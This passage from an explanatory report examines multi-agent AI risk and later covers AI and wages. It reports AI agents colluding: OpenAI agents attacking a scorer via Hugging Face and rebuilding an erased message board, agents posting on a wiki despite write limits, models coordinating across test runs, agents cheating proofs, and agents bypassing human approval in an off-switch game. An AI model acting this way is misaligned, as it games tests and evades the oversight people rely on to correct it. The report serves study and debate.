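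The investigators' evidence has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The transcripts were far too long for the three of them to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. These copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it.

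There have been other cases like the attack. Clark describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were allowed to read the internet but not write on it. In mid-June, they got around this and left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they asked each other for answers and shared ways to get past their restrictions. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and also used accounts that other agents had created.

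### Open and closed channels

Drexler's recommended conditions include limited channels between agents, and stopping communication altogether would be an obvious precaution after these incidents. The DeepMind researchers, quoted in The Indian Express, argue instead that developers should provide attractive channels that people can monitor, because agents without a legitimate channel will build hidden ones. In their experiment, the library spread the trick, but it also let prover-beta discover the fraud by reading other agents' proofs.

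The wiki and Hugging Face incidents support the first half of this argument, because in both cases developers had tried to isolate the agents and failed. They don't show that open channels would have prevented the damage. DeepMind's agents had open channels and still cheated on every remaining problem. Anthropic's pricing game is the only case in which the same agents did the same task with only the channels changed. Removing direct communication there seems to have changed how the agents colluded more than it changed the result.

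The two recommendations are compatible up to a point, since a designer can give agents few channels and monitor all of them. The difficulty in July was that a system meant for installing software could also be used to leave messages, and almost every useful computer system has similar unintended uses. Clark cautiously concludes from the DeepMind study that once agents communicate openly, people can use those channels to look for deception and perhaps intervene. This only helps if people read the channels, and the researchers in that study did not read one full of accurate complaints until afterwards.

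### Goals that outlast the task

In the pricing game, the sabotage experiment, DeepMind's study and the Hugging Face attack, the agents pursued what their task seemed to require, such as a profit, a finished program or a passing score. Anderson contrasts such context-dependent goals with goals that a system pursues in every situation, secretly if necessary. Yudkowsky has the second kind in mind when he predicts that AI systems will join forces against people.

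Short-lived goals can still be dangerous. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents turned to the same attack within hours, without needing a long-held plan. Anderson therefore warns that many copies could suddenly start to misbehave together, because something in a shared environment sets them off or because the behaviour spreads from one to the next. Evidence that current models have no lasting goals would not rule this out.

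The agents' tasks also largely determined whether they had anything to gain from cooperating. All the sellers could profit from a high price, and all of OpenAI's agents could benefit from a way to fool the scorer. The three translating agents could not all succeed, because the program could end up in only one language. Systems with different lasting goals would not automatically share an interest, nor would they necessarily be competing for something only one could win. To cooperate, they would have to find a bargain, as the pi and tree systems did in the earlier example, and then trust each other to keep it. The agents in each of these four cases also came from a single company, but the argument from competition depends on how systems from rival developers treat each other.

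Lasting goals could make collusion harder or easier. Some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed their own tasks partly because they had little time left or thought they had already failed. A system with a goal beyond the task would have more to lose, and might demand something in return or betray the group. But it could also repay loyalty later, and wait until nobody was watching.

Anderson expects groups of misbehaving agents to become more ambitious as AI improves. An agent with a larger aim is more likely to need help and so to recruit others, and the groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the most persistent. He accepts that the Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for this. The agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased it, as he would predict, but they never pursued any aim beyond passing their test. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would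 have done something worse in other circumstances.

Good behaviour in an experiment is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Prover-phi, which suspected it was being tested, demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. A system with a hidden goal could make the same demand to earn the organisers' trust.

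## How people could lose out though no AI seizes power

Collusion would harm people by ending competition between AI systems, but competition that works as intended could harm them too. Rivals have a reason to drop whatever slows them down, including safety tests, human employees and spending on people's welfare. This could happen even if no AI attacks anyone and nobody wants the result.

### A race that rewards carelessness

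*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

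A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum *μ*, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking. At *μ* = 2, the least able team could close only half its gap to the most able possible team by dropping every precaution.

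Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

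*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose *s* = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster under all three formulas when *μ* = 2.

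| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. The leader is careful only when it is far ahead, so a close race is dangerous, as in the earlier model of two states that race or pause.

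Less enmity and a larger *μ* both make the race safer in all three cases. Adding teams has a less consistent effect. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. Going from two teams to five therefore lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3% when *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5. If everyone's capability is public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

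Other results depend on assumptions that all three cases share: the winner takes everything, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and no team can inspect a rival's precautions or make a binding promise about its own. If a close second still earned a good income, teams would gain less by winning and would take fewer risks. The finding about knowledge also covers only knowledge of capability. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival was being careful might make restraint easier, so the model doesn't show that secrecy is safer in general. Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real developers, and the percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another.

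The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that a team needs some kinds of safety for its AI to be effective in the real world. Hanson similarly expects customers and courts to punish unreliable products. If each team regains half of what it gives up for safety by making a better product, the risk for five teams that know nothing about each other, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, falls from 60% to 20%. But customers reward only the safety they can see. They will abandon an assistant that deletes their files, whereas a flaw that appears only in a much more capable system won't reduce its developer's sales until it is too late.

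### Breeding AI

Competition also determines which AI systems developers copy and which they abandon. Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this is enough for AI systems to evolve by natural selection, because models differ, new ones inherit methods and data from old ones, and companies run more copies of those that earn more. He expects companies and armies under pressure to favour systems that take over human work, gain influence and deceive when it is useful. He therefore expects systems that give more to people to lose ground to those that give less.

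How much ground AI systems lose by giving resources to people depends on how much they give away. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources. One reinvests all its gains and grows by 20% a year, while the other spends a quarter of its gains on people and grows by 15%. After 50 years, the second group holds about 11% of the total, and after 100 years about 1%. If it instead spends only 1% of its gains on people, it grows by 19.8% a year and still holds 48% after 50 years.

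The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Wild animals that looked after themselves left the most offspring, whereas farmers chose which cattle would breed and produced docile ones. Developers likewise select AI systems for traits they want, which can include obedience. Even fierce competition need not favour selfish systems if customers don't want them. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would be dangerous if it escaped human control and copied itself without supervision.

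Anthropic acted like a breeder when it found Claude forming cartels in the vending-machine simulation and left out the training it blamed for this behaviour. But AI developers, like breeders, can select only for traits they notice. They also serve customers, some of whom may want an AI that obeys them and is ruthless towards everyone else. Mohseni therefore argues that lasting alignment depends on somebody reliably penalising misaligned variants, whether by monitoring them, retiring them or taking business elsewhere.

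Some traits also spread without anyone selecting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations that users posted and newspaper articles about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting, and developers now usually have to train it out. Anderson expects accounts of the attack on Hugging Face to reach training data too. He doubts that one incident will have much effect, but thinks repeated ones could make each generation of models more likely to form such groups.

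### Companies that nobody steers

Even if developers build obedient AI, people might still lose control of what many obedient systems do together. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several such stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In each, humanity dies out, although no single person or machine is the cause.

In one story, companies adopt software to assist their managers and later let it replace them. The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities team up with factories whose robots can make almost anything, until the group needs nothing from outside. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they rely on these companies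 for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Removing one of these companies would achieve little, because another would take over its part. Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues in much the same way no matter who carries out each step. He regards wars and economies as familiar examples.

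Christiano questioned the story in the discussion that followed. He argued that a company whose AI really served the shareholders could compete as hard as any other and still let them decide how to spend the proceeds. If they were running out of air, they would spend the money on air. An AI manager that saw the disaster coming could also explain it to the board. Critch answered that the board might have told its AI manager to stop consulting it because this slowed the company down. Every board would like all companies to slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses business.

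Christiano's objection works well when the only question is how a company spends its profits, since people's survival would cost a rich company very little. It works less well when competition itself does the damage. If ten companies share a river, each gains the full benefit of the water it takes but bears only a tenth of the harm, so together they may drain it even though each faithfully serves its owners. Critch and Christiano agree that the companies would need to strike a bargain, but disagree about how likely well-aligned AI managers are to reach one.

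### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to markets, cultures and states. People influence these deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these institutions depend on them. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so businesses have depended on people as both workers and customers. Customs and beliefs have depended on people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. But an ideology that AI systems passed on to each other could outlast the people it harmed.

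A state funded by taxes also depends on its people. It needs educated workers, willing soldiers, and citizens who mostly pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to this dependence. They note that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after autocratic governments began investing in education.

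Suppose that schooling a child costs a state 100 and brings in 150 in later taxes. Its rulers have a financial reason to run good schools even if they don't care about children. Now suppose companies replace most workers with AI, and the treasury makes up the lost income tax by taxing AI profits. The same child now brings in 20, so the state loses 80 on each child and keeps the schools open only because voters insist. Next, the state automates its offices, police and army, which had relied on thousands of people who could refuse an order. The companies that now fund the budget ask for land and energy for their data centres, and their products supply much of the voters' news. Elections continue, but a government that ignores the voters no longer risks a strike, a mutiny or a fall in revenue.

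Oil states offer a partial comparison, because they too can fund themselves without taxing wages. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, with much of the revenue in a public fund. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens generous benefits but no say in who rules them. So a state that can do without income tax doesn't automatically stop representing its people, and strong institutions may survive the change. But both countries still need people to staff their offices and armies, which a fully automated state would not.

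Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of the outcome. In the mild version, people live well on investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Economic growth would look excellent, which might hide this loss of influence. In the severe version, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, so they struggle to afford necessities, especially if wages have fallen. Only the severe version threatens people's lives, but people lose the power to correct course in both.

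### Well-behaved members of a badly behaved group

Researchers have begun to study, on a small scale, whether AI systems that each behave well also behave well as a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines this mathematically for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

The analysis starts from an existing model with one AI and one person. The AI can act, wait for permission, or switch itself off, and it is unsure whether its action would help or harm. Waiting lets the person block a harmful action, but the person may also mistakenly block a good one. In the example below, the person approves an action worth 1 unit about 73% of the time. The AI therefore waits if it is unsure enough, and goes ahead if it is confident the action would help. If its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with average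 *m* and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is, the AI waits as long as *m* lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β).

Suppose two AI agents each control an advertising campaign for the same company. Both σ and β are 1, so an agent on its own waits if *m* is at most 0.5. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, so each would ask the human manager first if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, with 40% going to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first. It leaves out switching off, which is always worse for the agent that does it.

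| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching its campaign whether or not agent 2 launches. Agent 2 can foresee this, so it launches too, and neither asks the manager. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited. Each launches because, if it waited, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to fail. Both agents want the company to make money and disagree only about which campaign will do that.

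Agrawal and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that accept correction alone also accept it together, however many there are. Agents with unrelated tasks might meet this condition, but agents that share a budget, a market or a battlefield would not, and even a small departure from it can be enough to break the result. An agent with an average of 0.4 waits when alone, but goes ahead if acting alongside another agent adds a bonus of 0.15, because 0.55 is above the limit. The model covers one overseer and agents that decide at the same moment without talking. The margins in the advertising example are also very thin, and a manager who never made mistakes would remove the problem, because waiting would then never be worse than acting.

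An earlier version of the paper has an example closer to the rivalry between states, although it falls outside the formal framework. Two national cyber-defence systems face a crisis. If both wait for their governments, each nation gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system does better to wait only if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one third. Two obedient systems could therefore both act without waiting for their governments because each expects the other to do so.

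In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents built on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents had to give business advice on problems that real companies had solved illegally, such as raising a bank's profits, which one lender had done through discrimination. In the other two, they had to write software. One program had to recommend news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

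With Anthropic's Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human judges who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused unethical requests more often, but when the researchers left out the refusals, about 78% of the ethics gap measured by an AI grader remained.

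The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and an agent preparing a financial forecast didn't consider whom the plan would hurt. Agents that objected had little effect, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a scheme that would maximise misinformation and asked a second agent to review it. The second agent approved the scheme, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

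Criminals can exploit the same weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group that had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for other copies of Claude.

Better models closed much, but not all, of the ethics gap between teams and single agents in Shen and colleagues' study. With Opus 4.5, the gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the business tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the hospital task, but stayed at 0.142 on the news task. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap, though for GPT-4.1 this was partly because single agents scored badly too. All of these models are now old. The study shows that agents can behave less ethically in a team than alone, but gives no reason to think that they always will. Its teams also worked for a single client, so it is weak evidence about companies that compete.

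### Whether people would let it happen

Owners and voters could intervene long before any of these processes ran its course. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also produce corrective feedback, as people who feel threatened organise, protest and vote. Drawing on a historian of war, he argues that technology creates options and people decide whether to take them. They may even react to AI before it arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

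Kulveit and colleagues did expect people to resist. They expect the pressures to reinforce each other, so that by the time people try to protect their jobs through politics, the companies replacing them have already used their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. They also expect companies and countries that hold out to fall behind those that don't. This reply is strongest late in the process. While states still need workers and taxpayers, people can strike, withhold taxes or vote for a share in the ownership of AI, and a government has to listen. Concessions would be much harder to win once the state no longer needed people's work or taxes.

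Jedlička's objection suggests that people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it isn't very reassuring, because he expects serious social conflict over AI and thinks the reaction could be as disruptive as AI itself. A backlash might lead to sensible rules, or it might bring to power a government that wants to use AI to control its own people.

Hanson is less troubled by displacement itself, because he sees it as historically normal. Every generation has been replaced by successors whose values and customs it would have found strange, and he is willing to count AI systems among humanity's descendants. Few people today would want their great-great-grandparents to have set today's values. But those successors were all human, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst past societies needed living people and tended to collapse if they could not feed them. A society run by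 AI for AI would not depend on people in this way.

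## Comparative advantage and whether it guarantees people a living

People might still earn a living after AI surpasses them at everything, because an employer can gain by hiring someone who is worse than the employer at every task. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo published in 1817 in an argument about trade between England and Portugal. Smith's claim about wages depends on it. Nobody in the debate disputes Ricardo's result, but they disagree about how much workers can expect from it.

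### Ricardo's law in numbers

In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Portugal is better at both. But suppose England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine. To get one unit of each, England then works 200 hours instead of 220, and Portugal works 160 instead of 170.

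Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or 100 meals in a day, and a person can make 1 design or 10 meals. The AI gives up one design for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, even though the AI cooks ten times as fast.

If they don't trade and each spends half the day on each task, the AI ends up with 50 meals and 50 designs, and the person with 5 meals and half a design. If they trade, the person can cook all day and sell five meals for half a design each, while the AI cooks 45 meals and makes 55 designs.

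| | Meals without trade | Designs without trade | Meals with trade | Designs with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Person | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The person and the AI both gain at any price between a tenth of a design and one design per meal. If many AI systems competed for the person's meals, they would bid the price up towards one design. None would offer more, because each could cook a meal itself by giving up one design. The person's day of cooking is therefore worth at most 10 designs to the AI systems.

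If the AI became ten times better at both tasks, it would still give up one design for each meal it cooked, and the person's day would still be worth up to 10 designs. If it became ten times better only at cooking, it would give up a tenth of a design for each meal, the same as the person does, and neither would gain from trade.

### Land, energy and a wage with no floor

The example assumes that the person has enough to eat. Suppose the land and energy that feed the person could instead run a second AI that makes 100 designs a day. Its operator could pay up to 100 designs a day for that land and energy, and would outbid the person, who earns at most 10. If AI then became ten times better at both tasks, the operator could pay up to 1,000, while the person would still earn at most 10.

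Ricardo's law holds throughout this example. The law compares trade with no trade, assuming that both parties survive either way, and it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of wages. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's pay.

The law also assumes that each party can refuse to trade and live from its own work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a hypothetical dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders its people to make wine. The dictator would still want each country to do what it does relatively best, but would alone decide how much the Portuguese received. They would die if they refused to work, whereas in Ricardo's example they could refuse to trade and still support themselves.

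### Scarce computing power

Smith's case depends on a shortage of computing power, which limits AI but not people. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he supposes that an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to produce either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The AI is five times better as a doctor, but it would have to give up $2,000 of engineering to provide $1,000 of medicine. So the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient.

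Readers objected that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that no amount of it would change the conclusion, because a society with more AI is richer, spends more, and always has something more valuable for AI to do. The cooking example supports his claim about the amount of computing power, since even with a thousand such AI systems, each would still give up a design for every meal it cooked. But people's pay could still fall if AI improved fastest at the work left to them, as in the case where the AI became ten times better at cooking and no better at design.

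Smith makes an exception for energy, which people and data centres both need. AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. He notes similar cases. Farming companies use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India, growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s.

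He thinks chips are more likely than energy to limit AI. Rock's law, a rule of thumb, says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little over time. This is weak evidence that chips will be the limit, because newer factories also produce far more computing power, and the price of computing power has fallen a lot despite Rock's law.

Smith also expects governments to intervene before people starve. In his 2026 repost, he describes the essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his original essay, objects that this is a different argument from the one he began with, which gave an economic reason why people will have work. Smith's prediction about governments may be right, but it relies on people's political influence,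 which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken as states stop depending on workers.

### Tabarrok's case and the fate of horses

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok relies more on history and consumer demand. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), he observes that machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800, yet workers have received 50–60% of income throughout. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the work people can.) When a machine makes one product cheaper, customers have more to spend on others, including some that people make. The printing press took over the most laborious part of producing books, but demand for books grew so much that more people became authors.

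Tabarrok adds that low-skilled workers have competed for three centuries with growing numbers of people who are better than them at everything, and their incomes have risen. But a talented engineer takes about twenty years to raise and then needs as much food as anyone else, and parents don't have children to meet employers' demand. Companies, by contrast, can build more AI whenever it earns more than it costs.

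Many readers asked Tabarrok about horses, which presumably kept a comparative advantage at something after the invention of engines. Their number in the United States peaked in the 1910s, and according to a World Economic Forum article (2015), it fell because one more horse was no longer worth its feed and care. Tabarrok replied in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that engines and horses were perfect substitutes, whereas people and AI have different strengths. He argues that an extra person can therefore free AI for the work it does best, and that people will produce more as AI becomes more plentiful. He adds that people, unlike horses, can own the machines, and will spend some of the profits from AI on things other people make.

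Tabarrok concedes that wages could still fall if people's products became so abundant that their prices fell faster than output rose. Suppose a cook goes from making 10 meals a day to 20, while the price of a meal drops from half a design to a fifth of one. The cook's pay falls from 5 designs a day to 4.

Engines were not perfect substitutes for horses at first. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. Tractors kept improving, and by 1960 there were 85% fewer horses than at the peak. Smith notes that calories were becoming cheaper at the time, but city land and people's time had become too valuable to use on horses. So even if AI makes food very cheap, people might not be able to afford somewhere to live.

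People are much more adaptable than horses, which could only push and pull. Adaptability will help people as long as there are kinds of work AI doesn't do, but it will help less as AI does more of the work people can do. A commenter on *What About The Horses?* objected that a human body needs about 100 watts, which amounts to a biological minimum wage. If an AI that was better at everything ran on 10 watts, the same power could run ten of them.

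### Sunlight and conquered land

Yudkowsky expects people to be as powerless against superintelligence as a horse is against an owner who decides to stop feeding it. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* replies to the claim that superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system offers so much more. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would refuse unless he wanted what the $77 would buy.

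People could trade for the sunlight only if the superintelligence wanted what they offered and couldn't get it using fewer resources. Yudkowsky thinks the superintelligence could almost certainly use the same sunlight to make more of what it values than people could. He points out that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth more to the settlers than Native Americans' labour.

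In the cooking example, suppose the AI gains 5 designs a day by trading with the person and could gain 100 by taking the person's land. Taking the land is then better for the AI unless doing so reduces its output by more than 95 designs a day. Ricardo's law implies only that the AI gains more from trading than from leaving the person alone.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why a superintelligence would want all the sunlight, and his simplest reason is commercial. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and that takes persistence. This is a good reason to expect AI that works hard at its tasks, but an AI could work hard without having a goal that more sunlight would always advance.

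A superintelligence that cared about people even slightly would spare Earth, because doing so would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky accepts this, and calculates that keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But people's survival would then depend on the AI's goals, so people would still have to solve at least part of the alignment problem.

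### What growth models predict

Economists have modelled what would happen to wages if machines could do every task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that enough computing power can replicate any worker's output and that the supply of it keeps growing. Wages then tend towards the value of the computing power it would take to replace the worker. In a simplified version with one kind of worker, total output approaches

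*A* × (*Q* + *c* × *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing power needed to replace one of them, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. Each worker earns *A* × *c*.

The cooking example works the same way as long as AI systems do some of the cooking. Each AI adds 100 designs a day, and the person saves a tenth of an AI's day, which is worth 10 designs. The person's wage stays at 10 designs as the number of AI systems grows from one to a thousand, but it falls from 9% of the total to 0.01%.

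Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, eight billion people would together perform about 10²⁸, compared with about 10²¹ for all of today's computers. If computers reached 10³⁰, workers would receive less than 1% of all income.

AI also takes over tasks in which people have a comparative advantage. The number of workers is limited, so if people alone did an essential task, such as producing energy, that task would eventually hold back growth. People may keep less essential work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but no employer would pay them more than AI would cost.

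Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so their work must be worth at least that much in the wider economy. This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would have to compete with AI for them. Restrepo, who advises Anthropic, thinks any fall in wages would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that total income from everything except computing power, including rent, would still rise. This would not help workers who pay rent and own no land.

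In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can collapse before machines can do every task. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of machines. More machines raise wages, because every product also needs some tasks that only people can do. Automation leaves fewer of those tasks for the same number of workers. Eventually some workers have to do jobs that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. With *K* units of machinery and *L* units of labour, this happens once machines can do a fraction *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks, which is half if *K* and *L* are equal and about 91% if there is ten times as much machinery as labour.

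Wages can rise forever if some tasks always remain for people and automation is slow enough. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give long-run wage growth of 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Wage growth rises to 18% a year when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, but falls to 6% when they take over 15%. If they take over more than 18%, the supply of machines grows too slowly to keep up with automation, and wages collapse.

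| Model | Assumption | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Some tasks always remain for people, and automation is slow enough | Rise for ever |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines become able to do every task | Collapse to what a machine earns |
| Korinek and Suh | Production also needs a fixed resource, such as land, and automation approaches completion | Collapse to what a machine earns |
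| Restrepo | AI can do every task, and only computing power and skill are scarce | Total at least as high as without AGI, but a vanishing share of income |

The collapse in the second row and the floor in the fourth are compatible because the models start from different points. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh start from workers whose wages machines have already raised, so these workers have more to lose. In their model too, workers whom machines can fully replace earn as much as they would in an economy without machines. Both models therefore allow wages to fall well below today's.

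Wages also depend on how fast automation happens. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within five years, wages collapse after about three. If the same burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year. The simulations hold the pace of technological progress constant, so wages could do better if AI sped it up.

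Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society reserves for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing. Customers sometimes create such jobs without any law requiring them. For example, computers have long been better than people at chess, but the best human players still earn a living from it.

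### Why nobody hires ants

Critics of the trade argument often say that AI won't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, driving pests away from crops, or leaving a house when asked. Grace guesses that a colony of a million ants could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean and would accept food worth $5 a day in return, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they have no way to tell them what to do or what they would get for it. Ants may also be unable to remember an agreement for even five minutes. People can talk to AI systems and make agreements with them, so these obstacles would not apply.

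People may be worse placed than ants in another respect, because AI might eventually do everything that people can, whereas people can't do many of the things that ants can. Grace adds that even a party with no skills can offer to move out of the way, and accepting may take the stronger party less effort than killing it. Such an agreement could save people's lives without giving them an income. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect the ant comparison with Restrepo's model, in which people keep earning because there are always other uses for AI's time.

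Ricardo's law leaves out the time it takes to make and supervise a deal. The person's ten meals save the AI a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. If explaining the order and checking the food takes longer than that, the AI is better off cooking the meals itself. An AI ten times as fast at both tasks would save only 14 minutes, but the person would need as long as before to understand the order. A slower, cheaper AI could handle the conversation, so the faster one would lose less time.

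The quality of human work is a harder problem for the argument from comparative advantage. In Ricardo's example, both countries' cloth is equally good. But *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate. A worse worker can also waste valuable materials or crash a delivery van, and even a very low wage might not make up for the damage.

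### Income from work and income from property

If an AI's operator can outbid the person for land, the effect on the person depends on who owns the land. A tenant who can pay only 10 designs a day will lose it. An owner could rent it to the operator for close to 100 designs a day, buy ten meals a day with 10 of them, and stop working. The growth models also imply that people who own machines, computing power or land can prosper even if wages collapse.

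Smith's claim that most people could keep well-paid jobs holds only if wages stay above the cost of living. The claim that people can live comfortably alongside AI requires only that they have some income, which could come from property or the state. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing what it earns. Without such a policy, people who own nothing would have to live on what they earn from work.

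Owning property helps only if others respect that ownership. An AI that could seize the land for less than the rent would have a financial reason to do so. If it did, the owner would be no better off than the tenant. Smith, whose claim about wages assumes that people own the AI, worries that it may one day demand ownership of the chips and data centres it runs on, and get it.

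## How long AI would need people, and what that need is worth

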